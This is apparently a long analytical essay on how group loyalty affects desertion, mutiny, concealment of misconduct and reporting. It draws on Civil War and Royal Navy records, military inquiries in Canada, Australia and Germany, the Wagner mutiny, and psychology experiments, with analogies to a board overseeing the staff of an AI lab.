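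The late desertions may have another cause. *First in Flight* treats desertion in North Carolina as resistance by small farmers, who made up most of the deserters and had long opposed the planters. Men from the same hill county shared a grievance and good places to hide, whether or not they were friends, so some of their apparent solidarity may just reflect shared reasons to leave. The Union army's worst winter, from late 1862 into 1863, would be a useful check, since defeats and quarrels over emancipation drove desertion to a high point. If changing norms explain Bearman's result, the advantage of the most close-knit Union companies should have shrunk during those months.

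The US Army in Vietnam showed the same pattern at a larger scale. *Organizational Weapons* finds that solidarity within small units was often high while the army as a whole was losing cohesion. Between 1970 and 1972 the army recorded 363 assaults with explosives on superiors and another 118 possible ones, and some units deliberately avoided the enemy.

McLauchlin argues that friends from home keep each other fighting only if each believes the others are committed to a common task. He adds that similarity should matter less when training gives people many chances to prove their commitment, and that the hurried training of Civil War armies offered few. This suggests that a lab can build a dependable team without hiring people who resemble one another. But a board that found a team's norms healthy in its first year would need to check them again after a failed launch, a round of layoffs or a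 bitter argument about strategy.

### How much difference a captain made

Most of this evidence concerns ties between equals. Ferrara and colleagues studied the captains who led each company in the Union army. Because it was a volunteer army, captains had to keep men in camp largely by persuasion. The study used records of 2.2 million soldiers to reconstruct each company's membership week by week, and its main analysis follows 8,537 companies in regiments that saw combat.

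The difficulty is to measure a captain's quality without simply rewarding those who had easy soldiers or quiet postings. Ferrara and colleagues first removed every week in which a company fought, about 8 percent of the total. For the remaining weeks they estimated

asinh(desertions) = κ_captain + κ_colonel + β′X + γ_week + ε

The left side is close to a logarithm of the number of deserters but is also defined when that number is zero, as it was in most weeks. X covers the company's size and type, how many men shared a county or nationality with each other and with the captain, and how strongly their home counties had voted for Lincoln. The colonel and week terms account for the regiment's commander and for events that affected the whole army. κ_captain measures how much more or less men tended to desert under a given captain than these other factors predict. The captain's quality score is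 κ_captain with its sign reversed.

By construction, a captain with a high score had few desertions in quiet weeks. The score did not depend on how the company had behaved under his predecessor, and a captain's age, wealth, literacy and earlier job did not predict it. But captains who scored one standard deviation higher worked in occupations that paid about 7 percent more in 1870, and their biographers more often described them as heroes, leaders or brave. The army did not promote them more often, so it seems not to have noticed the difference.

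In the main test, the researchers followed companies for a week before and after each of the war's 19 largest land battles. Desertions rose on the day of battle and over the next two days, by a total of 2.5 percent under captains in the better half and 4.3 percent under captains in the worse half. The two groups of companies had behaved alike before the battle. Individual soldiers with a better captain were 1.6 percentage points less likely to desert on the main day of a battle, when the average chance of desertion was 3.9 percent.

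The researchers measured the distance between opposing regiments on 125 battle maps to check whether better captains kept their men by keeping them away from the enemy. Units with better captains stood no farther away than others. More of their men died, and the captains themselves were more likely to die. The most likely explanation is that soldiers stayed with captains who took the same risks they did.

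Companies with good captains might still have differed from others in ways the records don't show, so the researchers used captains' deaths as a natural experiment. Whether a captain is killed has little to do with how his successor will perform in the next battle, which came 63 days later on average. The researchers compared companies that had gained a better captain with companies that had kept the same one, and used the old captain's death to predict the improvement. An improvement of one standard deviation reduced desertions on the day of the next battle by about 7.3 percent. The typical improvement after a death was 0.413 standard deviations, which corresponds to a reduction of about 3 percent (0.413 × 7.3).

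This is good evidence that captains caused some of the difference, but weaker evidence about dependence on one person. The researchers left out every company whose new captain was worse than the old one, so the test measures the benefit of gaining a better leader, not the harm of losing an excellent one. This exclusion also guarantees that the average change is an improvement. Ferrara and colleagues write in their conclusion that desertions spiked when leaders died. That would be direct evidence about dependence, but the test of captains' deaths does not estimate that effect.

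Other figures in the study suggest that companies could cope with losing a leader. The average company had three and a half captains and fewer than six deserters over its service, so most men stayed through several changes of command. They were attached to their captains, but they also had comrades, a cause and an enlistment contract to keep them there. A lab whose staff stay only because of its leader would cope less well with losing that leader.

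Differences between captains explained more of the variation in desertion than differences between colonels or generals, which the researchers attribute to captains' daily contact with their soldiers. Directors who want a decision carried out might therefore get further by persuading a dozen team leads than by addressing the whole company. They are also likely to misjudge whom to appoint. Union soldiers elected many of their captains, often for their wealth or popularity, but could not vote them out. Among captains who began in 1861, scores fell as the war went on, and the researchers suspect that soldiers with poor captains deserted because they could not replace them.

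In all of these companies, a good captain was persuading men to stay in the army that had given him his command. The data contain no group of captains who were dismissed by headquarters and then invited their men to leave with them. A board can use the study to estimate how much influence an immediate leader has, but not to predict what happens when the leader turns that influence against the institution.

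### Crews that turned on their captains

Mutiny, unlike desertion, requires men to act together. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) examines 62 mutinies in Britain's Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820, counting only cases in which seamen seized their ship or stopped its work. Earlier studies had mostly compared mutinies with one another, which cannot show how ships that had mutinies differed from ships that did not. The paper therefore adds a random sample of ships and years without a mutiny, with usable records for 179. It excludes the 1797 fleet mutinies at Spithead and the Nore because ships there influenced each other. The dataset for a later book, *The Genesis of Rebellion* (2020), includes 64 ships with full mutinies, according to ASU News' *ASU professor receives book award for social science history* (2021).

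Seamen mostly tolerated low pay, crowding and flogging. Hechter and colleagues call such hardships structural grievances, because they come with a low position and people expect them. Incidental grievances come from unexpected events, such as an epidemic, a cut in rations or a grounding. The study links both kinds to mutiny, and the link is strongest for sickness. The proportion of sick men was about three times as high on mutinous ships as on others, and the risk of mutiny rose sharply once a tenth of the crew was ill. Seamen tended to blame the captain for sickness, with some reason, since careful commanders such as Nelson kept their ships clean and well supplied with fresh food.

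Flogging shows how much expectations mattered. With other conditions held at their averages, raising the rate from zero to three floggings per man in a year lowered the estimated probability of mutiny by 5.9 percent. Beyond that, each increase in flogging raised the probability by more than the last. Going from seven to eight raised it by 1.5 percent, and going from 15 to 16 raised it by 10.9 percent. Seamen accepted punishment for shirkers, whose idleness could endanger everyone, but not punishment that seemed cruel or arbitrary. The study's main claim is that mutiny was most likely when expected and unexpected hardships came together. However, its model showed no significant interaction between them, so the evidence fits a simpler reading in which each added to the risk.

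A crew with a grievance still had to act together, under a law that punished mutiny with death. Seamen did this in two ways, and one or both appear in more than half of the cases. They swore secret oaths, which were themselves a hanging offense, so a man who had sworn was already in danger and had less to gain by backing out. They also signed round robins, protest letters with the signatures arranged in a circle so that officers could not tell who had signed first. A round robin lets everybody see how many have joined while protecting the person with the lowest threshold in Granovetter's model, meaning the one who needs the fewest others to join before acting.

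The organizers of a mutiny were often the men who kept order on the ship. Petty officers, the experienced seamen who supervised others, made up about 13 percent of mutinous crews but about 30 percent of the 199 men the authorities named as leaders. The equivalent in a lab would be senior engineers and team leads, who might lead a revolt that the board was counting on them to calm.

The records suggest that crews with more ties mutinied less often, even though ties could make it easier to organize. Hechter and colleagues measured how many men had served with a shipmate on an earlier vessel, and what share of each crew was Irish, since Irish seamen had particular reasons to resent British rule. On ships with few such ties, a one-standard-deviation rise in the Irish share went with a 15 percent increase in the probability of mutiny, compared with 3 percent on ships with many. They infer that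 captains could govern well-integrated crews more easily. The finding is tentative, because one test of this interaction fell just short of the usual standard of significance, and prior service together is a crude measure of trust.

Many of these mutinies were attempts to reach someone above the captain. A seaman with a complaint about his officers had to submit his petition to those same officers, who typically ignored it. About 65 percent of the mutinies took place in harbors and anchorages, and in the fullest model a ship sailing with a fleet or squadron had about six times the odds of mutiny of one sailing alone. In 1799 the crew of the Impetueux refused to go to sea until they could deliver a letter about their captain's floggings to an admiral. They were loyal to each other and wanted the navy to oversee their captain. Cohesive staff can likewise help a board oversee a chief executive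 if they can reach the directors without going through the chief executive. Otherwise, the directors may not hear of a problem until work stops.

Hechter and Pfaff's study of the Nore mutiny, summarized in *Social Order and the Genesis of Rebellion*, found that the rebels' control over information about a possible amnesty was a critical reason the mutiny lasted. Directors facing a staff revolt therefore have reason to tell employees their terms directly instead of relying on the revolt's organizers to pass them on.

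### What the records leave out

Desertion and mutiny are easy to notice, but counts of them are still uncertain. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Desertion, Cowardice and Punishment* gives an official figure of just over 200,000 Union desertions, while some estimates reach 280,000. Records imply that about 10 percent of Confederate soldiers deserted, but an army historian writing in 1920 put the figure at 45 percent without documenting it. McLauchlin suspects that units under-reported desertion to tell commanders what they wanted to hear.

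Under-reporting of desertion could affect comparisons between captains as well as the totals. A Union captain who listed missing men as sick would look like one whose men did not desert, both in camp and in battle. If he listed them as dead, his company would also show the higher death toll that seems to mark a good leader. False records cannot fully explain the pattern, because better captains were themselves more likely to die, and a captain's death is hard to fake. But the quality score could still reflect both a captain's ability to keep his men and his ability to make his records look good, which a safety committee would want to tell apart.

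Costa and Kahn's results have a similar weakness. A company can hardly hide a permanent desertion, but a man's friends can answer for him at roll call if he is away for one night. Companies of old neighbors may have had fewer absences or been better at covering for them. The navy had a partial remedy because the captain and the master each kept a log, and the Admiralty could compare the two. One man could not easily leave out a mutiny, but two officers who agreed to omit something smaller, such as a brief grounding, could still have produced matching logs.

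Military records don't show misconduct that a group successfully conceals, so the groups best at concealment will tend to look like the best behaved. At an AI lab, researchers can count resignations and open letters, much as historians count deserters and mutineers, but they can't count the test results that a team agreed not to mention. Evidence about loyalty that keeps a group silent comes mostly from cases where the concealment failed and investigators could question the people involved, as happened with the Canadian Airborne Regiment.

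## Inquiries into military units that closed ranks

Canada sent the Canadian Airborne Regiment, a paratroop unit, to Somalia in December 1992 as part of a US-led force. On the night of 16 March 1993, soldiers from its 2 Commando tortured and beat to death a prisoner, 16-year-old Shidane Arone. Military spokesmen blamed a few "bad apples". A public inquiry later showed that discipline in 2 Commando had been failing well before it left Canada. Its soldiers had repeatedly refused, as a group, to tell investigators what one of them had done.

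### How bad news stopped rising in the Canadian Airborne

The Canadian Airborne Regiment's three rifle companies, called commandos, each came from a different infantry regiment of the Canadian army. They lived in separate barracks and openly disliked one another. Winslow, an anthropologist working for the inquiry, drew on more than 50 interviews, mostly with former Airborne soldiers, for *The Canadian Airborne Regiment in Somalia* (1997). Winslow noted that officers came and went while enlisted men tended to stay, so the men developed their own authority system.

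*Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), the report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Deployment of Canadian Forces to Somalia, describes warnings that the army received and then forgot. After a soldier in the Airborne Regiment killed a civilian with a machete in a bar fight in 1985, a general investigated and recommended that the regiment accept only mature, trained infantrymen. The colonel who commanded the regiment from 1990 to 1992 never received the general's report and did not ask for it. In 1990 somebody burned the car of a strict platoon commander in 2 Commando. Nobody identified the culprits, and the army transferred the officer early.

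On the evening of 2 October 1992, while the regiment was training for Somalia, soldiers illegally set off military pyrotechnics at a party in the junior ranks' mess. 2 Commando's duty sergeant reportedly called the military police, and early the next morning somebody burned his car. Later that day members of 2 Commando fired off more pyrotechnics and ammunition at a party in a park, perhaps because they expected a search of their rooms.

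On 5 October three soldiers told a warrant officer they had been at the party in the park. One of them, Private Brocklebank, took sole responsibility for the pyrotechnics. The warrant officer and the company sergeant major thought he was covering for the others, but his minor charge discouraged further investigation. The commission saw this apparent confession as a variation on the wall of silence. Another of the three was Clayton Matchee, whom prosecutors later charged with Arone's murder, though he never stood trial.

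Lieutenant Colonel Morneault, who commanded the regiment, tried most of the obvious ways to find the culprits. He assembled all ranks and promised firm but just treatment to anyone who confessed by 9 October, and severe treatment to anyone he caught afterwards. A search of 2 Commando's rooms turned up illegal ammunition and 34 Confederate flags, which his predecessor had banned from public display. He also sent the commando out for several days of training to press the culprits to come forward. One corporal confessed to throwing pyrotechnics at the mess, but nobody explained what had happened to the car.

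Some of the men who should have passed information up the chain of command also held it back. A soldier admitted his part in the mess incident to his platoon warrant officer, who did not tell the company sergeant major. A soldier in 3 Commando told the police that his own warrant officer had advised him not to take a lie-detector test. Winslow recalls in *Misplaced Loyalties* (2004) that officers of the other commandos, who could have reported what they knew about 2 Commando, told her it was "none of their business".

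Above the regiment, the news became vaguer at each level. The table follows the officers' own testimony to the Commission of Inquiry.

| Officer | What he learned of the October incidents | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Morneault, regimental commander | Most of the events, but not who burned the car | Proposed leaving 2 Commando in Canada unless the culprits came forward |
| Beno, Morneault's superior | The incidents, and by 9 October that 2 Commando was probably responsible | Asked for Morneault's replacement, mostly citing poor training |
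| MacKenzie, area commander | A general overview, with little about the car | Responded negatively to the plan to leave 2 Commando behind |
| Reay, deputy army commander | Disciplinary problems in broad terms | Made no specific inquiries |
| Gervais, army commander | That a car had burned at the base | Did not connect the fire with the Airborne |
| De Chastelain, head of the armed forces | Nothing until 1993 | Nothing about the incidents |

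These accounts do not fully agree. MacKenzie testified that he would have mentioned the burned car to Reay and Gervais at the time, while Reay said he first read about it in 1993. After a prisoner's death, officers also had good reason to say they remembered knowing little. The commission was openly skeptical and concluded that enough information had reached senior commanders to prompt questions. A general at army headquarters proposed an investigation of the whole regiment. Gervais agreed, then changed his mind after talking to MacKenzie and Reay. The commission described this as "wilfully remaining uninformed".

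Loyalty among soldiers therefore explains only why information was blocked at the lower ranks. Senior commanders did not ask for it, and the commission thought they acted as if supervising a subordinate closely might suggest a lack of confidence in him. Beno had assumed that military police reports would reach the other headquarters without his involvement. When the regiment's next commander dropped six members of 2 Commando from the mission, Beno could name only one of them, and he said that even receiving their names would have been interference.

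Nobody would have spotted a problem from routine statistics either. In 1992 the regiment held 62 summary trials, its usual way of dealing with disciplinary charges, while six other infantry battalions each held between 44 and 80.

The army replaced Morneault with Lieutenant Colonel Mathieu in late October. Morneault had a list of soldiers whom his officers and senior sergeants considered troublemakers, but he did not give it to Mathieu or Beno. Mathieu first saw the whole regiment on 9 November, and four days later Beno declared it ready for operations. The sergeant whose car had burned had also left, but almost all the suspects went to Somalia. 2 Commando's sergeant major testified that the departures of Morneault and the sergeant suggested troublemakers could defy authority without being punished.

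Soldiers there appear to have mistreated prisoners before 16 March without being punished. Winslow suggests that Arone's killers may have taken this as unofficial approval, though she accepts that nobody can know. They also belonged to a group with a tradition of protecting its members. Speaking up was dangerous. When Major Armstrong spoke out about shootings by Canadian troops on 4 March, he was advised to wear a flak jacket and leave Somalia early, in case a drunken fellow soldier took revenge.

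### Why the commander from outside learned least

A second Canadian case involved a company of the Royal 22e Régiment rather than paratroopers. The company served at Bacovici, in Bosnia, between October 1993 and May 1994, under the command of an armored regiment. According to Winslow, its members were reluctant to take problems to a commanding officer from another regiment. The company ate, lived and worked apart from the others, with little control from headquarters.

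When some soldiers traded on the black market, their company made them pay the profits into the regimental fund instead of bringing charges. Neither the commanding officer nor his sergeant major heard about this. Soldiers also testified that they had kept quiet about heavy drinking to avoid humiliating their regiment.

The black marketeers faced a penalty, so their comrades may have felt they had dealt with the offense properly. A research team that quietly corrected a faulty safety test could feel the same, while other teams kept making the same mistake.

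The commanding officer at Bacovici had full command authority over the company but was badly placed to learn its secrets. Canadian regiments influenced their members' promotions, so a soldier who embarrassed his own regiment could suffer for it long after the mission ended, and a temporary commander could do little to protect him. It was also more shameful to tell an outsider than a member of the regiment. The commander had his own reason not to pry, because officers across the force increasingly thought it wrong to meddle in another unit's affairs. A military board of inquiry found that people did not see the company's separateness as abnormal, since its men belonged to a different regimental "tribe".

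A head of safety whom a board recruits from outside could be in a similar position, with formal authority over teams whose members owe their careers to someone else. Outsiders can still be useful. Members of the unit that relieved the Canadians at Bacovici heard about the misconduct and reported it. An outsider with several sources of information, such as test logs and former employees, depends less on what the team tells them.

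### Australia's patrol commanders

In March 2016 the chief of the Australian army asked for an inquiry into rumors that special forces had killed prisoners in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, spent more than four years on it, and his team interviewed 423 witnesses. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) sets out credible information that special forces soldiers unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. Brereton judged that none of these was a disputable decision in the heat of battle. "Credible information" here means roughly that there are reasonable grounds to suppose something happened, which is not a finding of guilt. Brereton found allegations unsubstantiated in 28 other incidents that he examined in detail.

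He placed most of the responsibility on a few patrol commanders in the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS). They were only corporals and sergeants, but non-commissioned officers (NCOs) like them controlled entry to the regiment and regularly had new officers under them during training. On their first deployment to Afghanistan, those officers nominally commanded these men. Officers who tried to regain control faced ostracism and often got no support from their superiors. During raids, officers usually watched from a distance for sound tactical reasons, so they could not see what happened inside a compound.

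Brereton wrote that the patrol commander was a "demigod" to a junior soldier and could make or break his career. The report describes a practice called "blooding", in which patrol commanders told new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. The patrol would then leave a weapon or radio beside the body and agree on a cover story. Patrols probably first carried these "throwdowns" to avoid questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Some officers suspected that patrols were doing this, but regarded it as a defense against unfair scrutiny. Patrols later used throwdowns to hide killings of prisoners.

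The officers and staff above the patrols made deception easier without knowing about the killings. They thought it disloyal to doubt men who were risking their lives. Staff embellished reports of lawful engagements with stock phrases to keep higher headquarters from asking questions. Legal officers explained what a report had to state to show that soldiers had followed the rules. Patrol commanders learned which descriptions would satisfy headquarters. When Afghans complained, the officers who first assessed the complaints generally looked for evidence against them.

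The Canadian commanders had received too little information, while Australian headquarters received regular reports in the expected form, some of them fabricated. A regulator could also receive fabricated reports in the expected form if it told labs exactly which statements make a safety report acceptable and then checked only for those statements.

The rumors came out partly because some insiders confided in a sociologist whom the head of special forces had hired to review the command's culture. According to the Inspector-General's report, witnesses often told the full story only after two or more interviews, and some used techniques they had learned for resisting interrogation. The inquiry could compel testimony, which can get witnesses to talk but also make convictions harder to obtain. The law stopped prosecutors from using the testimony against the person who gave it, and Brereton warned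 that witnesses might be unwilling to repeat their evidence to prosecutors.

Brereton recommended that police investigate 19 people. More than five years later, in April 2026, police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, a former SAS soldier and Australia's most decorated serviceman, and charged him over the deaths of five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. He denies murdering anyone, and the case was still before the courts in October, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026). In an earlier defamation case, a judge found him responsible for several killings, but civil findings require less proof than criminal convictions.

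### The KSK company in Germany

In May 2020 German police searched the home of a sergeant major in the KSK, the army's special forces command, and found weapons, ammunition and explosives. The KSK's second company was already under suspicion because a witness had described Hitler salutes and far-right music at a farewell party in 2017. The KSK could not account for about 48,000 rounds of ammunition and 62 kilograms of explosives. A KSK captain wrote to the defense minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, that soldiers were ignoring or tolerating right-wing extremism in the ranks.

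Kramp-Karrenbauer concluded that part of the KSK had become independent of the chain of command under a "toxic" leadership culture. That summer she dissolved the second company, which had about 70 soldiers, and did not replace it. Some of its members could move to other companies after checks. The ministry also put KSK training under the control of the wider army and tightened ammunition accounting. A year later, she decided that the KSK as a whole could continue.

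The KSK's commander had meanwhile let soldiers hand in ammunition anonymously and without punishment, which led prosecutors to investigate him. Like the Australian immunity, this gave up some accountability in return for something, in this case the ammunition. But the soldiers could leave cartridges in a box without explaining anything, while the Australian witnesses had to give an account of events.

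Overseers can also have friends in the group they oversee. Germany's military counterintelligence service was responsible for detecting extremists in the KSK, and investigators suspected one of its members of leaking information about the May search to a KSK soldier. An evaluator who works inside a lab for years might face a milder version of the same temptation.

### Prigozhin and the Wagner Group

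The Canadian, Australian and German soldiers hid things from their superiors, but the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, openly fought its superiors in June 2023. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a businessman who held no military office. After the mutiny, President Vladimir Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner and had paid its fighters about 86 billion rubles (about $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. The defense ministry supplied ammunition. But Prigozhin recruited many of the men himself, including convicts whom he promised pardons, and he and his field commander, Dmitry Utkin, gave the orders. When shells ran short, Prigozhin publicly blamed the defense minister and the head of the general staff.

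On 10 June the ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have put Wagner's fighters under its control. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don while a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. The president of Belarus then negotiated a deal under which Prigozhin would move to Belarus and prosecutors would drop the charges. The column turned back the same day on Prigozhin's orders.

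Five days later Putin met Prigozhin and his commanders. By Putin's account, he offered to let them keep serving together under one of their own senior officers, and many nodded, but Prigozhin said the men did not agree. Prigozhin and Utkin died in a plane crash on 23 August. Putin then required members of units like Wagner to swear an oath to the state, and many former Wagner fighters later signed state contracts.

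The state paid for Wagner, but its money and supplies reached the fighters through Prigozhin, whom they saw as their leader. Shareholders and directors may have a similar problem if a founder hires the staff, sets their pay and takes credit for the computing power that investors provide. The mutiny is weaker evidence that the fighters were devoted to Prigozhin. Convicts needed him to keep his promise, some fighters may not have known where they were going, and if Putin's account is true, many commanders were open to serving under someone else. The offer Putin described, to keep a group together under a colleague it already respects, might help a board more before a confrontation than after one.

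### Well-run posts in Bosnia

Close-knit units in isolated places do not always go wrong. In October 1998 Winslow visited Canadian troops in the former Yugoslavia and saw units that she considered successful. Their commanders had paired older, experienced NCOs with young soldiers and chosen especially mature NCOs to run the most isolated posts. The commanding officer, company commanders and senior NCOs visited every unit almost weekly. The soldiers had strong ties to one another and to their superiors.

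2 Commando had lacked this kind of NCO. Its master corporals, the lowest rank with authority over other soldiers, lived and socialized with the men whose offenses they were supposed to report. According to testimony before the Commission of Inquiry, some of the unit's NCOs were afraid of their soldiers.

But experienced NCOs are not enough, because the Australian patrols had them too. Pairing a seasoned patrol commander with a new soldier also made "blooding" possible. The more important difference may be that Canadian officers kept coming to see for themselves, so soldiers regularly met someone other than the NCO who controlled their daily lives.

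Winslow's observations are encouraging but limited. The defense department arranged her trip, and she did not report how much misconduct the units had or whether the visits reduced it. Soldiers can also behave well only during a weekly visit. For a lab, the closest equivalent would be a senior safety official who often sits in on a team's work and talks to junior researchers, instead of waiting for the team lead's report.

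### Disbanding, mixing and closer supervision

Canada disbanded the Airborne Regiment in 1995, after television stations broadcast videos that included a degrading initiation ritual. Disbanding a unit breaks up a group whose members would not name the guilty, and it removes the reputation they were protecting. It also punishes members who did nothing wrong, and may teach other units to hide their problems better. The Bacovici case gives good reason to doubt that disbanding the regiment was enough in Canada, because the soldiers in that case were loyal to units that the government kept.

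The Canberra Times reported that the Australian army would disband only one SAS subunit and later form another with a new name and command structure. The head of the defense force also accepted all 143 of the Brereton inquiry's recommendations, according to The Conversation. A new name may help soldiers make a fresh start, but it will not change much if the same NCOs still decide who joins and whose careers advance.

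Mixing means moving members of a troubled group into other groups. Before the Airborne left for Somalia, Beno suggested transferring 26 members of 2 Commando and five members of the reconnaissance platoon within the regiment. MacKenzie thought scattering about 25 men would achieve little, and the Commission of Inquiry agreed. A few privates might well adopt the habits of a better-run company, but the men Beno suggested moving included sergeants and master corporals, who would have had authority over soldiers in their new companies. Transfers can also concentrate difficult soldiers in one unit, and other regiments had sometimes used the Airborne as a "dumping ground" for theirs.

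Mixing might also make an organization more united against its overseers. Winslow cites the argument that Britain's regimental system protected civilian government, because officers who competed for their regiments were less likely to act together as an army. By this reasoning, a lab with several rival teams may be less likely to unite against its board, but the board will find it harder to learn what goes on inside each team.

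Closer supervision has the strongest case of the three, although no one has shown that it works best. It addresses the problem that investigators documented most fully, senior officers' failure to look. It also preserves useful bonds, and a commander can start it before a scandal. Its main weakness is that supervisors still depend partly on what people choose to show them. The Inspector-General's report therefore recommends official helmet cameras, which Brereton considers perhaps the most powerful single safeguard. Some soldiers had worn their own cameras in Afghanistan, and the footage exposed at least one apparent war crime. Automatic records of test runs could serve the same purpose in a lab if the team cannot edit them.

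### What inquiries cannot show

Governments order inquiries after something has gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often close-knit groups behave well. Suppose that 80 of an army's 100 units are close-knit, and that every unit has a 5 percent chance of a scandal. On average, five units will have a scandal, and four of those will be close-knit. Someone who read only the five inquiries might blame cohesion even though it made no difference.

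The Commission of Inquiry reported that in June 1992, 17 members of 2 Commando had formal warnings on record, compared with nine in 1 Commando and seven in 3 Commando. But the military police also met silence in 3 Commando, where one soldier said he would not reveal information about a burned car even if he had any. This suggests that a norm of silence can exist in a fairly well-behaved group, and that investigators may notice it only when the group has something serious to hide.

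Accidental gunshots were a better warning sign. Courts and commanders convicted 19 members of the Canadian force in Somalia of firing their weapons by accident, while units in Yugoslavia averaged four to six cases. The commission took this as evidence of poor self-discipline. A gunshot in camp is harder to conceal than a beating, so the comparison depends less on soldiers' willingness to report each other. But these figures come from the mission itself, so they couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to send the regiment.

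Brereton found no consistent pattern of misconduct in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which served in the same war as the SAS, and attributed this to its officers having kept practical command of operations. But he acknowledged that his team might have been less successful at breaking that regiment's code of silence. He had no doubt that even in the SAS, witnesses had sometimes kept the truth from him.

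Testimony has its own distortions. Senior officers were defending their reputations, and Winslow interviewed Airborne soldiers after the government had disbanded their regiment, when many were still upset about it. She accepted that time and press coverage had affected their accounts. Inquiries can still reconstruct how a particular piece of news failed to reach a commander, in more detail than a survey of soldiers' willingness to report. But 2 Commando had weak NCOs, heavy drinking and poor supervision as well as strong loyalties, so no inquiry can isolate the effect of those loyalties on what happened in the autumn of 1992.

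## Experiments on group loyalty, honesty and performance

Psychologists can vary loyalty in small experiments, which is impossible in a historical case such as that of the soldiers in the autumn of 1992. They assign people at random to closer or looser groups, or ask some participants to think about loyalty, and then compare how hard people work, whether they cheat and whether they report one another.

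### Pressure to speed up and to slow down

In 1951 the psychologist Stanley Schachter and three colleagues separately varied how attached people felt to a group and what the group seemed to want. Women students cut out cardboard for checkerboards, each believing that teammates elsewhere were finishing the pieces she had cut. The experimenters told some women that they had been placed with teammates who would like each other, and told others that no such match could be found. Teammates could communicate only by notes, which the experimenters secretly replaced with their own. The first notes were neutral, but in both conditions later notes urged some women to work faster and others to slow down.

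When the notes asked them to slow down, women who expected to like their teammates slowed down more than the others. When the notes asked for more speed, that expectation made little difference. The first finding fits the claim that cohesion enforces whatever norm a group has, but the second does not.

One explanation is that the experimenters obviously wanted checkerboards. A woman could agree to work faster without caring about her teammates, but slowing down meant disappointing the person in charge. Similarly, if a lab's rules already require staff to report bad results, a close team with a norm of openness might report only slightly more than a loose team, while a close team with a norm of silence might report far less. However, a similar 1954 experiment by Leonard Berkowitz found that cohesive groups conformed more in both directions, so the asymmetry may have been due to chance.

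These teams existed only on paper, whereas *Group Cohesiveness in the Industrial Work Group* (Seashore, 1954) surveyed 228 groups of workers at a machinery manufacturer. Close-knit groups were more likely than others to produce well above or well below the factory average, and they tended to be above it when they felt the company supported them. This fits Janowitz's condition, though a survey can't rule out that the company simply treated its productive groups better.

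### Do close groups perform better?

Most later research measured cohesion and performance without varying what the group wanted. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) combined 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people. The average correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation was positive in 61 of the 66 tests. The relationship was much stronger in sports teams than in other groups.

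| Groups | Tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sports teams | 8 | 0.54 |
| Military units | 10 | 0.23 |
| Other existing groups | 13 | 0.20 |
| Groups formed for a study, cohesion measured | 12 | 0.16 |
| Groups formed for a study, cohesion manipulated | 23 | 0.22 |

Mullen and Copper left out experiments that manipulated something else alongside cohesion, keeping only the control groups from those experiments. Neither Schachter's experiment nor Berkowitz's is among the 49 papers. The average therefore reflects whatever norms the groups already had, such as the desire to win in most sports teams. A board cannot learn from it how a close team behaves when its members want something different from what the organization wants.

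Research on military units, covering 39 samples, found a higher correlation of 0.40 between cohesion and group performance, and a correlation of 0.20 between cohesion and individual performance. More cohesive units also had slightly less indiscipline, with a correlation of −0.14. This last figure is the most relevant to oversight, but it is also one of the least certain because few samples measured indiscipline and close units may be better at hiding it.

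Mullen and Copper also found a stronger link between cohesion and performance in studies whose measures of cohesion relied more on commitment to the task. After they allowed for the overlap among task commitment, liking and group pride, neither liking nor pride made a detectable difference. Studies of athletes from 2000 to 2010 show a similar gap, with performance having a correlation of 0.45 with task cohesion and 0.11 with social cohesion.

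But *Cohesion and performance in groups*, a meta-analysis from 2003, found that liking and pride were related to performance as well. It also found a stronger link when team members' work was more interdependent, while Mullen and Copper had found no significant difference. Researchers agree that task commitment matters but disagree about whether friendship does. A lab has some reason to think it could break up a clique of friends without losing much performance, but not enough to be confident.

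In seven studies that measured both cohesion and performance more than once, early cohesion correlated at 0.25 with later performance, while early performance correlated at 0.51 with later cohesion. Success seems to affect cohesion more than cohesion affects success. A team that has just trained an excellent model will probably be close-knit because of that success, so its directors shouldn't treat the closeness as evidence that the next model will be good or that the team's safety tests were careful.

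### Essays about fairness and loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 142 online workers to write short essays, some on why being just is more important than being loyal and others on the reverse. All of them then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each of seven offenses, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They gave separate ratings for when the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close family member.

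People who had written an essay arguing for fairness averaged 4.98 on willingness to report someone, compared with 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, and a repeat with 151 people produced a difference of 0.36. The essay made almost no difference to whether people would report a stranger. For reporting a friend, the averages in the first experiment were 4.65 after the fairness essay and 3.96 after the loyalty essay.

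The relationship affected willingness to report more than the essay did. In the same experiment, average willingness to report fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.00 for a family member. A company's code of conduct may therefore have the most influence on reports about close colleagues, but people are also much more reluctant to make those reports.

The questions were hypothetical, and the essay instructions came close to revealing which answer the researchers wanted. In another experiment, 157 workers wrote about being either fair or loyal to their fellow workers, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by a previous participant. They rated whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. The ratings averaged 4.36 after the fairness essay and 3.72 after the loyalty essay, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. This was closer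 to a real report, but the careless worker was a stranger, and participants lost nothing by reporting them.

None of these experiments had a control group that wrote about neither value, so the results can't show whether thinking about fairness made people more willing to report or thinking about loyalty made them less willing. A lab would want to know this before deciding whether to talk more about fairness or less about loyalty. In a newspaper article about their research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. They suggested emphasizing fairness in mission statements, or presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to the greater good.

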